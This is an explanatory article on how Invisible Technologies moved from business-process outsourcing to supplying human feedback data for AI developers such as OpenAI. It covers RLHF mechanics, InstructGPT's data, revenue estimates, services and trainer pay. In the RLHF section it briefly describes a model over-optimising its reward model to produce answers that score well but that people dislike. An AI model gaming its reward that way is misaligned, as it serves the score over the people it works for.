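# How Invisible Technologies moved from business-process work to human feedback for AI models

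## The company before 2022 and the training method that needed its workers

Invisible Technologies is an American company that uses software and remote workers to do tasks for other companies. Francis Pedraza started it with several co-founders in 2015. For most of its first seven years it sold a form of business-process outsourcing, in which a company pays an outside firm to do routine office work such as data entry or order handling. In 2022 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hired Invisible to help improve its language models, and other AI developers followed. They needed people to rate the models' answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly.

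Little has been published about the company's early years, and most of it comes from the company's marketing, its investors and interviews with Pedraza. The fullest outside account, Iain Martin's 2025 Forbes profile *Control Freak*, also draws on an interview with Pedraza.

### An assistant for people who had none

Invisible's early product was a bot that took jobs from customers by email, text or phone, passed them to the company's human "agents" and later sent back the results. Pedraza told the start-up news site Vator that he had wanted such a service for himself because he was delegating more than 40 hours of work a week, and any assistant he hired would soon have needed an assistant too. Agents booked flights, arranged meetings, drafted messages, and found leads for salespeople and candidates for recruiters.

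Accounts differ on how far this was a service for executives. *Invisible*, a profile by the analyst firm Sacra, mentions an executive-support plan with a minimum spend of $2,000 a month and describes the company as serving some individual professionals before it turned to businesses. But at the launch, Pedraza told Vator that most buyers were already companies and that he was aiming at staff below the rank of vice-president, who had no assistant. The label "assistant service for executives" probably fits that one plan better than the company as a whole.

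The company formally launched with $2.6 million of seed funding, which the funding database Parsers VC dates to 18 October 2018. Prices started at $10 an hour, and Vator reported 200 client companies. Pedraza said the service saved about $75,000 a year for each employee who used it. That figure holds if an employee hands over 16 hours of work a week, each hour is worth $100, and an agent at $10 an hour takes no longer than the employee would, though this last assumption is generous.

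By late 2020 the company was calling its product "worksharing". In F2F's *Startup Spotlight #38*, an interview from the pandemic period, Pedraza presented this as a new category that combined outsourcing with automation. Level Equity's *Invisible Technologies*, a short entry by a fund that lent to the company, defines it similarly. The sales copy in Built In SF's *Invisible Technologies* offers a monthly subscription and lists what customers used it for most: transforming data, generating leads, tagging data, gathering research, running and testing workflows, and managing outreach. Tagging data is also common in AI development, but the copy doesn't specify what the tags were for. TechBeat (2023), a podcast, still used the term "worksharing" to introduce the company at the start of 2023.

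Invisible pitched its service by criticizing the alternatives. A customer story published by Prisma, one of Invisible's software suppliers, says that ordinary outsourcers suit simple, high-volume work. It also says that robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed routine, breaks down when a company's routine is unique to that company. Pedraza criticized the outsourcers more harshly, telling F2F that they did badly on nearly everything, including price. These claims come from Invisible and its supplier, and neither offers a comparison to support them.

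### The digital assembly line

Invisible called its system for doing the work a "digital assembly line". A client described a task, usually on a video call, and Invisible's staff wrote it down as a sequence of steps. In Pioneers of AI's *The start-up fixing AI's errors*, a 2025 podcast episode, Pedraza compares the steps to Lego bricks. Invisible had connected hundreds of software tools to its platform and used them for every step they could handle. Remote contractors did the rest. On the podcast For Your Innovation, Pedraza described the job as finding "the right technology or the right person for any given step".

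In an example from Sacra, when a client wants a meeting, one agent looks for gaps in the calendars while another prepares a briefing document, and software handles the repetitive parts. The platform combines the work, so the client sees one result. A dashboard shows what each job cost, such as 15 expense reports at about $1.83 each.

Pedraza's accounts differ slightly on whether people or software came first. At the launch, he told Vator that people did a job first, and that the company then documented their process and automated it piece by piece. In 2025, he described automating as many steps as possible and giving people the rest, which he called the "last mile". The earlier account seems more believable for a young company with an unfamiliar task. In either case, Invisible had to be good at finding people quickly, writing instructions for them and checking their work.

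### DoorDash's menus

In March 2020 restaurants closed their dining rooms, and thousands tried to join delivery apps at once. DoorDash, one of the largest American delivery apps, had to enter each restaurant's dishes and prices into its system before it could take orders. According to Forbes, it was racing Uber Eats and Grubhub to sign restaurants, and the outsourcing firms that normally entered the menus had shut. Invisible had no offices to close, and Pedraza recalls an email from DoorDash's chief executive asking for help.

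The menus were difficult to process because they came in different formats. A menu could be a photograph from a Korean restaurant, a pizzeria's spreadsheet or a link to a sushi restaurant's website. Spreadsheets had rows and columns, but rarely the ones DoorDash used. Photographs had to go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of text into text, and then each price still had to be matched to its dish. According to Pedraza, no single tool could handle all the formats.

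*Boosting onboarding speed for DoorDash*, a marketing case study by Invisible, describes a seven-step process. Invisible says it set benchmark standards in the first 10 days, had a team of 200 and a custom OCR tool for menu photos within 30, and had connected its work to DoorDash's internal systems by day 90. It claims 1.5 million data points structured each month, 233% faster onboarding and a 50% cut in onboarding costs. The team size and hiring speed are the most informative of these figures, since the percentages depend on a starting point that Invisible does not give. A later version, *Boosting onboarding speed for leading international on-demand delivery platform*, repeats the percentages without naming the client.

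Pedraza says similar work followed for Uber, Grubhub, Delivery Hero and others, which made food delivery the company's first big line of enterprise business. Forbes puts revenue for 2020 at $3 million. Pedraza says the company became profitable in 2021, when revenue was running at $11 million a year. Prisma wrote in an undated story that revenue quadrupled within a year, which roughly fits those figures. The share of revenue that came from DoorDash is unknown.

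### Why investors stayed away

The contract came when the company was close to failing. Forbes reports that four co-founders had left and Pedraza had gone back to a few loyal early investors for more money. Most venture capitalists had refused to invest because they thought services businesses were hard to scale, run and defend against competitors.

The prejudice against services firms has a sound economic basis. A software firm can sell another subscription at almost no extra cost, while a services firm that doubles its sales has to pay for roughly twice the labour. Sacra notes that Invisible's margin comes from what it can charge above wages and what it saves through automation. Custom work makes this worse, because what a team learns from one client may not help with the next. Pedraza accepts much of this argument. He told Pioneers of AI that Silicon Valley sells customers the tools for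 baking a cake and leaves the baking to them, because the baking is messy and differs in every kitchen. He said that customers want the cake, and that a shared software platform would keep the custom work affordable.

Some investors agreed with him. Deepwater, then called Loup Ventures, joined the seed round and explained its decision in a note on "human as AI", its term for people working behind a software interface to do what software could not yet automate. Deepwater forecast that people would play a part in "delivering and training AI" for a decade or more. As an investor, it was not an impartial judge of the business, but its forecast about training was a good one. Despite this support, Invisible raised only about $7 million before it turned a profit, by Pedraza's count.

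### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI had its own labour problem. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments.

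Their remedy was RLHF, which earlier researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games and then applied to summarising text. It has three stages.

First, people receive prompts and write the answers they think a good model should give. These answers are called demonstrations. The developer trains the model further on them, the same way it trained the model on internet text, until the model tends to answer in the same manner. But demonstrations are slow to write, and they don't include comparisons between better and worse answers.

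So the next stage collects comparisons. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. The rankings are preference data, and the developer uses them to train a separate reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Nobody tells the reward model what the number should be. Training only pushes it to give the preferred answer of each pair a higher number than the rejected one, by making this quantity small:

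loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between the two scores, it gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

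Reinforcement learning comes last. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person rates anything at this point; the reward model stands in for them. It is an imperfect stand-in, and a model that chases its scores too hard will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, so that the model maximises

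r(prompt, answer) − β log( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

where p_old is the probability that the model gave the answer after the imitation stage, p_new is the probability now, and β sets how much drifting away costs. The developer can then gather comparisons on the improved model, fit a new reward model and go round again, which means more work for the people doing the ranking.

### InstructGPT

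Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting models InstructGPT. For the human part OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They had to pass a screening test, which looked among other things at how well they spotted harmful answers. The training data were small by the standards of the field:

| Stage | Training prompts | Contractors wrote | OpenAI's customers wrote | What people added |
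|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row somewhat overstates the amount of writing, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction. The second row understates the number of comparisons, because ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36.

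The result that drew attention was that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The contractors who produced the training data also did most of the judging, but a separate group who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training. Although people preferred the small model's answers, it did not know more than the large one, and RLHF made models worse on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of the original next-word training back in.

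The method also needed relatively little computing. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending on this kind of training was more cost-effective than spending on a bigger model. That finding was promising for a firm that could supply the people.

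The model's behavior depended directly on the quality of the contractors' work and of their instructions. InstructGPT tended to hedge, and the researchers suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward modesty about what one can know. For example, when they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. InstructGPT hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact, less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one person judged each, to save money. OpenAI generally told them to skip anything they lacked the expertise to assess. That was workable for story prompts and advertising copy, but not for tasks where only a specialist could tell a right answer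 from a plausible one.

*InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors to this training method, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference data without a separate reward model but still needs human judgements. The human work has also changed. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms are recruiting specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes a start-up that builds simulated jobs in which AI agents can practise.

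Ouyang and colleagues named two suppliers, including Scale AI but not Invisible. Scale had also transcribed menus during the pandemic, a service that *Scaling Menu Transcription Tasks with Scale Document* (Ford and Lee, 2020) advertised in November 2020. A company could evidently sell both kinds of work, since Scale, a competitor of Invisible, already did.

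## When and how the work for OpenAI began, and whether it was a pivot

OpenAI approached Invisible in early 2022, probably around March, about eight months before it released ChatGPT on 30 November. The date of the approach comes from Pedraza. OpenAI did not respond to reporters who asked about the relationship, and the contract is not public.

### The date

Three published accounts agree closely on when OpenAI approached Invisible. On Pioneers of AI, Pedraza said that OpenAI came to him "in early 2022" with a training problem. Forbes places the call two years after DoorDash's in March 2020. Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers*, published in September 2024, gives the spring of 2022. A call in March 2022 would fit all three. But Forbes interviewed Pedraza and Reuters quotes him, so the agreement rests mostly on his own account.

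Pedraza told Reuters that OpenAI wanted a partner to supply RLHF because an early version of ChatGPT hallucinated and nobody could trust its answers. His claim about hallucination is credible, since InstructGPT still hallucinated after RLHF.

One company statement suggests an earlier start. In *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise*, Fitzpatrick (2025) wrote that Invisible had supported language models "over the past 4 years", which would mean since 2021. However, Matthew Fitzpatrick only became chief executive in January 2025, and neither Pedraza nor Forbes mentions work for AI developers in 2021. He was probably rounding up from three and a half years.

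The earliest evidence from outside the company is an article published by the news site Semafor on 27 January 2023, *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*. Without naming Invisible, Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% were labelling data, and the other 40% were programmers creating examples from which models could learn to code. One applicant described a five-hour unpaid test in which he had to explain his approach in written English before solving the problem. The article's date implies that the hiring started in late July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out.

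In April, Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) made the link to Invisible. Its reporter had obtained screenshots of internal messages showing that hundreds of Invisible's contractors, with the title "advanced AI data trainer", worked with OpenAI. The reporter also had a recording of a March 2023 staff meeting at which Kamron Palizban, Invisible's vice-president of operations, explained why OpenAI wanted fewer of them. The recording is the best evidence that the contract was real and large, because Palizban was talking to his own staff, not promoting the company. Business Insider treats the cut as the end of the hiring spree that Semafor had described, but does not give Invisible's share of the 1,000.

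None of this proves that the work began before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and no outside source shows an Invisible worker on an OpenAI project before that date. One would expect hundreds of trainers by March 2023 if the work had started in early 2022. But if Invisible could hire as fast as it says it did for DoorDash, it could conceivably have hired all of them that winter.

Pedraza's date is still the most likely, and two other facts fit it. The 2022 InstructGPT paper does not list Invisible among its suppliers, which suggests that Invisible started working for OpenAI after that data had been collected. OpenAI had also just lost a supplier, Sama, whose workers in Kenya had labelled harmful content and which ended the partnership in February 2022, according to Business Insider. No source connects Sama's exit with the call to Invisible, though, and classifying descriptions of abuse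 is a different job from correcting wrong answers.

### Students at $5 an hour

In an early, undated job advertisement titled *AI Data Trainer*, Invisible Technologies looked for college students, preferably native English speakers, to label prompts and write answers for an AI model at $5 an hour. It described the job as a summer internship that might become full-time work. If the internship was for the summer of 2022, Invisible wrote the ad within months of OpenAI's call.

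However, Invisible Technologies' *What is Invisible*, on a Sri Lankan job board, has nearly the same text and the date 12 December 2023 in its web address. The job had become "AI Data Labeler", but it was still a summer internship. Someone was evidently copying the text without revising it, and the internship could just as easily have been for summer 2023.

The ad is more useful as evidence about the workers. Pedraza told Pioneers of AI that Invisible had met OpenAI's need by quickly hiring people with PhDs and master's degrees in almost every subject, but the requirements in the ad were good written English, an analytical mind and a personal computer. Invisible Technologies' *Director of Operations*, another undated ad, describes an AI training team of hundreds, from "bright high school graduates to PhDs & professors". Pedraza's account probably fits the later years better than the first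 year.

By the time of the director's ad, Invisible had several AI developers as clients and more than 1,800 agents and specialists. If it did have "hundreds" of AI trainers, they were probably still a minority of that workforce.

### The case for and against "pivot"

A start-up pivots when it drops its main product, or lets it shrink, and builds a different one. Invisible had been entering menus for food-delivery companies since 2020, and Sacra's profile of the company calls the DoorDash work a breakthrough. Sacra's own analyst Jan-Erik Asplund therefore gets the starting point wrong in *Invisible vs Mercor*, where he describes roughly a pivot, writing that in 2022 Invisible "shifted gears" from assistants for executives to RLHF.

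Pedraza describes two businesses side by side rather than a change of direction. One trains AI models and the other helps other companies use them, and he calls them the "yin yang" of the company.

A good deal of evidence supports him. Invisible's staff worked with OpenAI's researchers much as they had with DoorDash, turning a vague need into a procedure and then finding people to carry it out. For OpenAI, the procedure involved finding ways to make the model fail, grading its answers, writing better ones and working out what further data would help. The director in the job ad would have done the same for other AI clients, agreeing with each one what it needed and mapping the process. The commercial pitch was also similar. DoorDash had not wanted to build a department for typing in menus, and Reuters reports that Invisible spared AI developers from managing hundreds of trainers.

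Invisible also kept its business clients. The director's ad mentions customers in insurance and solar power. In December 2026, Invisible's website still showed the logo of Grubhub, one of the delivery apps that became clients after DoorDash, though the logo is weak evidence that Grubhub still had a contract.

However, Asplund has a point about the work itself. DoorDash bought finished office work, which anyone could check by comparing a menu in its database with the photograph it came from. OpenAI bought answers and judgements that were valuable only for what a model learned from them, and checking an answer about chemistry takes somebody who knows chemistry. So Invisible had to recruit in new places, and its experience with menus was not much help. Pedraza gives the example of writing to a university's physics department to ask whether anyone there would like to train a model.

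In 2022, Invisible added a second business to its first and ran it with the same methods, so "pivot" is a misleading description of that year. Whether the second business later became the main one depends on its share of revenue.

### Revenue

Forbes reports that Invisible's revenue was $3 million in 2020 and $134 million in 2024. In 2024 the company made $15 million in EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). For the years in between, only growth rates and estimates are available.

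One growth rate comes from the Inc. 5000, a magazine's annual ranking of fast-growing private American companies. In a sponsor's text for AFCEA NOVA, a defence-technology association in Northern Virginia, Invisible cites three-year growth of 2,342% from the 2024 list, which covers 2020 to 2023. An increase of 2,342% makes the final figure 24.42 times the first:

revenue in 2023 = (1 + 23.42) × revenue in 2020

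Starting from $3 million, that gives $73 million. But Invisible Technologies (2025) announced that revenue "more than doubled" between 2023 and 2024, so 2023 revenue must have been less than half of $134 million, or under $67 million. The simplest explanation is that Forbes rounded up. Revenue between $2.5 million and $2.74 million in 2020 would round to $3 million and put 2023 revenue between $61 million and $67 million, consistent with the announcement. Sacra's estimate of $60 million is just below that range.

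SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M at $2B+ valuation* (2025) puts the company's growth from 2020 to 2024 at more than 48-fold. That figure appears to be the company's own "24x" multiplied by its own "more than doubled", so it doesn't independently confirm either claim.

There are conflicting figures for Invisible's revenue in 2021, the last year before OpenAI contacted the company. Pedraza says revenue was running at $11 million a year, while Asplund reports $3.75 million in *Invisible at $134M in revenue*.

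| Year | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3 million, probably rounded up | Forbes |
| 2021 | $11 million a year (running rate) | Pedraza |
| 2021 | $3.75 million | Asplund |
| 2023 | $60 million (estimate) | Sacra |
| 2023 | $61–67 million | Calculated from the company's growth rates |
| 2024 | $134 million | Forbes and the company |

Both figures for 2021 could be true. A running rate scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so a company that grew very fast in the autumn could have finished 2021 at a rate of $11 million after taking in much less. But the two figures imply different roles for OpenAI in the company's growth. On Sacra's number, revenue had grown only modestly since 2020 and then rose sixteenfold in two years, which suggests that OpenAI's business made the company successful. On Pedraza's, revenue had already roughly quadrupled before OpenAI contacted the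 company, then grew about sixfold by 2023. The fourfold rise that Prisma reported supports Pedraza's number. None of these sources gives a figure for 2022.

Even if Pedraza is right, more than 90% of the increase between 2020 and 2024 came after 2021. Forbes and Sacra both attribute the growth to the OpenAI contract and later contracts with other AI developers.

How much of the money came from AI training is unknown. No source found splits revenue between AI training and other work. A rough calculation for OpenAI alone is possible, using three numbers:

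- Pedraza told Reuters in 2024 that more than 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI.
- Asplund puts what Invisible charged AI developers at $30 to $45 an hour.
- The student ad offered 20 to 40 hours of work a week.

A thousand people working those hours all year at those rates would bring in between $31 million and $94 million, or 23% to 70% of revenue in 2024. The true figure could fall below this range, since projects stop and start. But OpenAI was only one of several AI developers among Invisible's clients, so AI training probably made up most of the company's revenue by 2024. If so, Invisible had changed its main business within about two years while keeping the old one open.

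### From "worksharing" to "services-to-software"

The company's description of its work changed more slowly. The term "worksharing" goes back at least to November 2020, when it appeared in the headline of an article about Pedraza, according to Parsers VC. In the ads for AI trainers and their director, Invisible offered a "modern outsourcing platform" and "Operations-as-a-Service". In 2024, two years after OpenAI's call, the slogan in the footer of Invisible Technologies' *About Invisible* was "The Operations Innovation company".

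By 2025 descriptions of Invisible had come to include "AI". The text for AFCEA NOVA described it as an "AI Process Platform", and by September it was called "the AI software platform for the enterprise".

That last phrase came with an announcement on 16 September 2025 that Invisible Technologies had raised $100 million in a round led by Vanara Capital, a new investment firm founded by former staff of the private-equity company TPG. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) attributes the valuation to unnamed people familiar with the deal. A year earlier, Pedraza had told Reuters that the most recent share sale valued the company at $500 million, a figure Reuters could not confirm.

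Invisible said it had raised $144 million in total, which leaves $44 million from before this round. Pedraza had told Reuters that the company had raised only $8 million of primary capital, meaning money investors pay a company for new shares. Loans may explain part of the gap, since Forbes describes him borrowing against the company to buy shares back from investors.

Invisible had a financial reason to call itself a software company, because investors pay more for a dollar of software revenue than for a dollar of services revenue. The 2025 valuation was about 15 times the previous year's revenue, while Sacra put the multiple at 8.3 in early 2024. But Invisible still had the costs of a services business. Asplund estimates that trainers received $15 to $20 of the $30 to $45 an hour that Invisible charged, so wages took about half of each sale. The "AI Software Platform" in the announcement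 had five parts, and one of them, the Expert Marketplace, consisted of human experts. SiliconANGLE continued to call the company an "AI data provider" despite the new label.

Asplund sees a second pivot here, away from AI developers, which were starting to train on data made by other models, and towards banks and insurers. Invisible has clearly turned towards large businesses, but it has not stopped working for AI developers. In March 2026 it agreed to buy WeCP, a maker of technical tests for job candidates, to strengthen what it now called its "AI Training business", which had its own platform, Meridial. In June 2026 Invisible's home page listed model training first among its services, ahead of back-office automation, contact centres and forecasting.

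*Introducing the Benchmark Integrity Project*, from January 2026, still described Invisible Technologies as "the AI software platform for the enterprise". By December 2026, its company page used "services-to-software" instead, under a claim that it had trained more than 80% of the world's top AI models. "Trained" can only mean that Invisible contributed to the training, and the page doesn't list the models. OpenAI is not among the clients named there, although Invisible had named it in the text for AFCEA NOVA the year before. The sales argument, however, is close to the one Pedraza was making before OpenAI called. The company says most AI projects fail because businesses go "straight to software" and skip the human work.

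## What the services are and how the company described them

Invisible provides four kinds of services to AI developers: demonstrations, preference data, adversarial testing and evaluations. They differ in what the trainer produces and how the developer uses it.

| Service | What the trainer produces | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An answer, or both sides of a conversation | Trains the model to imitate it |
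| Preference data | A ranking of several model answers, or a score for each | Trains a reward model, or trains the model directly on the choices |
| Adversarial testing | Prompts that make the model fail, with a record of each failure | Finds weaknesses and tries to fix them |
| Evaluation | Judgements of the model's answers | Measures how good the model is, or whether a new version is better |

The same person might do all four. An undated job advertisement, Invisible Technologies' *Advanced AI Data Trainer*, groups the duties under "train", "evaluate" and "test". Trainers would spend most of their time writing "examples of ideal conversations", playing both the user and the AI. They would also judge whether the AI had its facts right and interpreted them correctly. For testing, they would try to "break" the AI by forcing mistakes, then document those mistakes. The ad doesn't mention ranking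 answers, which presumably came under "evaluate".

In practice the categories overlap. If a trainer gives one answer a 6 and another a 3, the developer can use the pair to train a reward model, which makes it preference data, or average the month's scores and compare them with last month's, which makes it an evaluation. The trainer does the same work either way and may never learn how the scores were used. The developer has to choose between training and testing, because a model usually does better on prompts it has trained on than on new ones, so a test that reuses them makes the model look better than it is. The InstructGPT researchers kept their test prompts separate for this reason. Adversarial testing can also produce training data, since a prompt that makes the model fail, together with a corrected answer, is a demonstration.

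Invisible Technologies' case study *Ranking and optimizing RAG AI models for leading enterprise AI platform* describes a project that produced both preference data and demonstrations. The client sold retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It could not properly evaluate or improve its model because its data had too few annotations and comparisons. Invisible's experts completed more than 1,100 rating and ranking tasks, checking the search results and reference material behind each answer. They then edited the best answers into ideal ones to serve as demonstrations.

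### A contractor's routine in 2023

The best description of the daily work comes from a contractor who trained OpenAI's models through Invisible. He spoke to Business Insider anonymously in April 2023 because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he gave the reporter a demo.

A trainer started a shift by opening an internal browser and looking through the team's task list. One task was to have a conversation about a random topic "with browsing disabled", which presumably meant that the model could not search the web. The trainer typed a prompt, and the model produced four answers. For each one, the trainer picked the types of error from a drop-down menu, which included factual inaccuracies, spelling, grammar and harassment, and then gave a score from one to seven. Seven meant "basically perfect", so the score measured quality, although Business Insider calls it a ranking of how severe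 the errors were. Finally, the trainer wrote what a perfect answer might be, and the result went to OpenAI and to Invisible's quality checkers.

One such task can yield six comparisons for training if the four scores all differ, as a ranking of four answers did for InstructGPT. The ideal answer adds one demonstration. Ties lower the count, so scores of 7, 5, 5 and 2 give only five comparisons with a winner. Ties were probably common on a seven-point scale, since four random scores would all differ only 35% of the time, and real scores tend to bunch together more than random ones.

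The scores also contain some information that a ranking lacks. A 7 and a 1 are much further apart than a 5 and a 4, but in both cases the standard loss for a reward model uses only which answer scored higher.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it used the scores. It could have turned them into comparisons for a reward model, averaged them to track the model's progress, counted the error labels to see how often the model hallucinated, or done all three. The written answers look like demonstrations, but OpenAI might have kept some as reference answers for grading later models.

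Trainers also read conversations between the AI and its users and picked out messages that might be illegal, private, offensive or full of errors. Some worked on the models' coding or creative writing, and others on getting the models to avoid certain statements.

Invisible judged its trainers on "quality" and "throughput", according to Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager, in the recording that Business Insider obtained. The two conflict, since a trainer who checks every fact finishes fewer tasks. When OpenAI wanted fewer contractors in March 2023, Invisible used these measures to choose which 31 to drop. Some had underperformed, and some were new and had not passed certification, though Invisible let many move to a different OpenAI team.

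### How Invisible described the work to customers

In April 2024, Invisible Technologies' AI enablement page listed RLHF and "supervised fine-tuning", which means training a model on demonstrations. Subject experts, including people with PhDs, would write "demonstration data" for tasks ranging from summarising complex data to expert conversation. The company also offered "adversarial training and red team exercises" to find and reduce a model's weaknesses. In a red team exercise, a group attacks a system to test it. Adversarial training is strictly a later step, in which the developer trains the model on the attacks that worked. Invisible may have sold both services, or it may have used the two terms for the same one.

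Much of the page advertised services unrelated to rating answers: RAG, reports compiled from scattered sources, and workflows that chain several models together. These would interest an ordinary business more than an AI developer. The page also included a long list of ethical commitments, including a safe working environment, ethical sourcing of data and clear ways to report problems. Invisible cited compliance with SOC 2 Type II, a data security standard that outside auditors check, but cited nothing comparable for its treatment of workers.

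*Supervised fine-tuning vs. RLHF*, Invisible Technologies' explainer for potential customers, recommends demonstrations for clearly defined tasks with good labelled data, and RLHF where quality is a matter of human judgement. It also acknowledges that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them too highly, and that some raters are better than others.

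The explainer also wrongly gives RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) as another name for training with a reward model. In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the preferences instead of people.

### The chatbot case study

Invisible's most detailed claims about this work are in a case study that was online by April 2024. Invisible identifies the client only as a "leading AI developer", and the company had several AI developers as clients by then. The client wanted a chatbot to answer users' questions reliably. Earlier contractors had missed the client's targets for quality and volume, and its researchers were spending their time managing manual work.

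The work included RLHF and adversarial natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a person or a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the adversarial version, people write examples that the model gets wrong.

Invisible says its team was processing more than 500 "data points" within 24 hours of the client's first approach. Recruiting and training a workforce takes longer than a day, so the first team must have consisted largely of people the company already had. Invisible says that in under two months, 487 operators were completing more than 5,000 tasks a day. It doesn't say whether a task is the same as a data point, so the growth rate is unknown.

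The second figure comes to about ten tasks per operator per day. With eight-hour shifts, that is about 47 minutes per task, which is slow for choosing the better of two answers but reasonable for checking facts and writing a good answer. The operation was also large by the standards of early RLHF. If each task covered one prompt, the team would have needed only a week to cover as many prompts as were used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

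The accuracy claim is harder to interpret. Invisible Technologies reports "accuracy ratings of nearly 95%", which it puts at 10% above "the benchmarking standard". That standard would be about 85% if the 10% means percentage points, or about 86% if it means a proportion. Neither the standard nor "accuracy" has a definition, and several are possible:

- The share of tasks that passed a check by Invisible's own reviewers.
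- The share that matched answers the client's researchers had already agreed on.
- How often two trainers gave the same judgement.
- How often the chatbot itself was right.

The figure of nearly 95% is unlikely to measure agreement between trainers if the tasks were mostly comparisons of answers, because InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Agreement that high is more believable for NLI, where an example usually has a correct label. The most natural reading is that a reviewer passed nearly 95% of the work, in which case the figure depends on how strict the reviewer was. To check it, a reader would need to know what the tasks were, who marked them, how many they marked and how often a second marker agreed.

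Academic researchers often leave out such details too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged data. Researchers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but reported whether the annotators had been trained for only 18.7%, and their language proficiency for 24.0%. They made their guidelines available for 34.1%. They reported less when people were evaluating a model than when they were building a dataset.

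The audit relied on a language model to read the papers, though the model's labels matched the final human labels about as often as two human readers' labels matched each other. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that a missing detail doesn't prove bad practice. Invisible's 95% figure may likewise be sound, but a customer can't compare it with a rival's.

Invisible also claimed that the client launched six months sooner. A later version, Invisible Technologies' *Launching a leading LLM 6 months faster*, specifies that this means sooner than expected, but does not state whose expectation it was or whether it dated from before the earlier contractors failed. Its accuracy headline is "+10%", and the 95% appears further down.

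In April 2026 Invisible Technologies was advertising another fast start in *Data labeling at the speed of thought*. An AI research company was comparing suppliers and needed a trial run on tasks involving code. Invisible says it built the software for the trial in 14 hours and delivered the data four days after the first phone call, using more than 50 trainers. It gives no accuracy figure this time and does not say whether it won the contract.

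### "80% of the world's top AI models"

The same page repeats the company's claim about more than 80% of the top models. In its explainer on RLHF, Invisible Technologies says instead that its experts have "trained and fine-tuned 80% of the leading foundation models". Neither text lists the models, and the company page doesn't either.

"Trained" could cover anything from years of work on a model to a single batch of ratings. "Top" depends on who ranks the models, when, and how many they include. The percentage of models can also differ from the percentage of developers. If five developers make the top ten models, and three of them make eight, a supplier that worked for only those three could claim 80% of the models after working for 60% of the developers.

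Invisible could clear up most of this by publishing the list, its date and the smallest contribution it counted. The developers would then need to confirm that they had used Invisible's data in those models. They may not want to, since OpenAI has kept most of its data work private and other developers may have similar reasons to do so.

The claim could well be true. Pedraza told Pioneers of AI that most developers of foundation models use some combination of Invisible, Scale AI and Turing, another supplier. If so, Scale AI and Turing could probably make a similar claim. The percentage would show that Invisible had many of these developers as customers, but it would be weak evidence of how much Invisible contributed to their models.

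### Pay

Pay in Invisible Technologies' job ads rose modestly with the demands of the work. The general trainer's job started at $15 to $20 an hour and required no degree. *Advanced AI Data Trainer (Finance)* offered $18 to $22.50, and *Safety AI Data Trainer* offered $22.75 to $26.

| Job | Advertised pay per hour | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Student internship | $5 | College students |
| Advanced AI data trainer | $15–$20 | Anyone, worldwide |
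| Finance trainer | $18–$22.50 | People with an advanced degree and extensive experience, worldwide |
| Safety trainer | $22.75–$26 | Residents of the US or Mexico with excellent English |

In its finance ad, Invisible asked for an advanced degree and extensive experience in areas such as portfolio management, mergers and auditing, but described the job as "an entry-level role" for people early in their careers. It had evidently pasted a list of finance skills into its general ad. The finance job paid about $3 an hour more than the general one. Some of the listed tasks, such as predicting how an event at a "Source Company" would affect an "Impacted Company", are quite specific and seem to describe a particular client's product for analysing business news.

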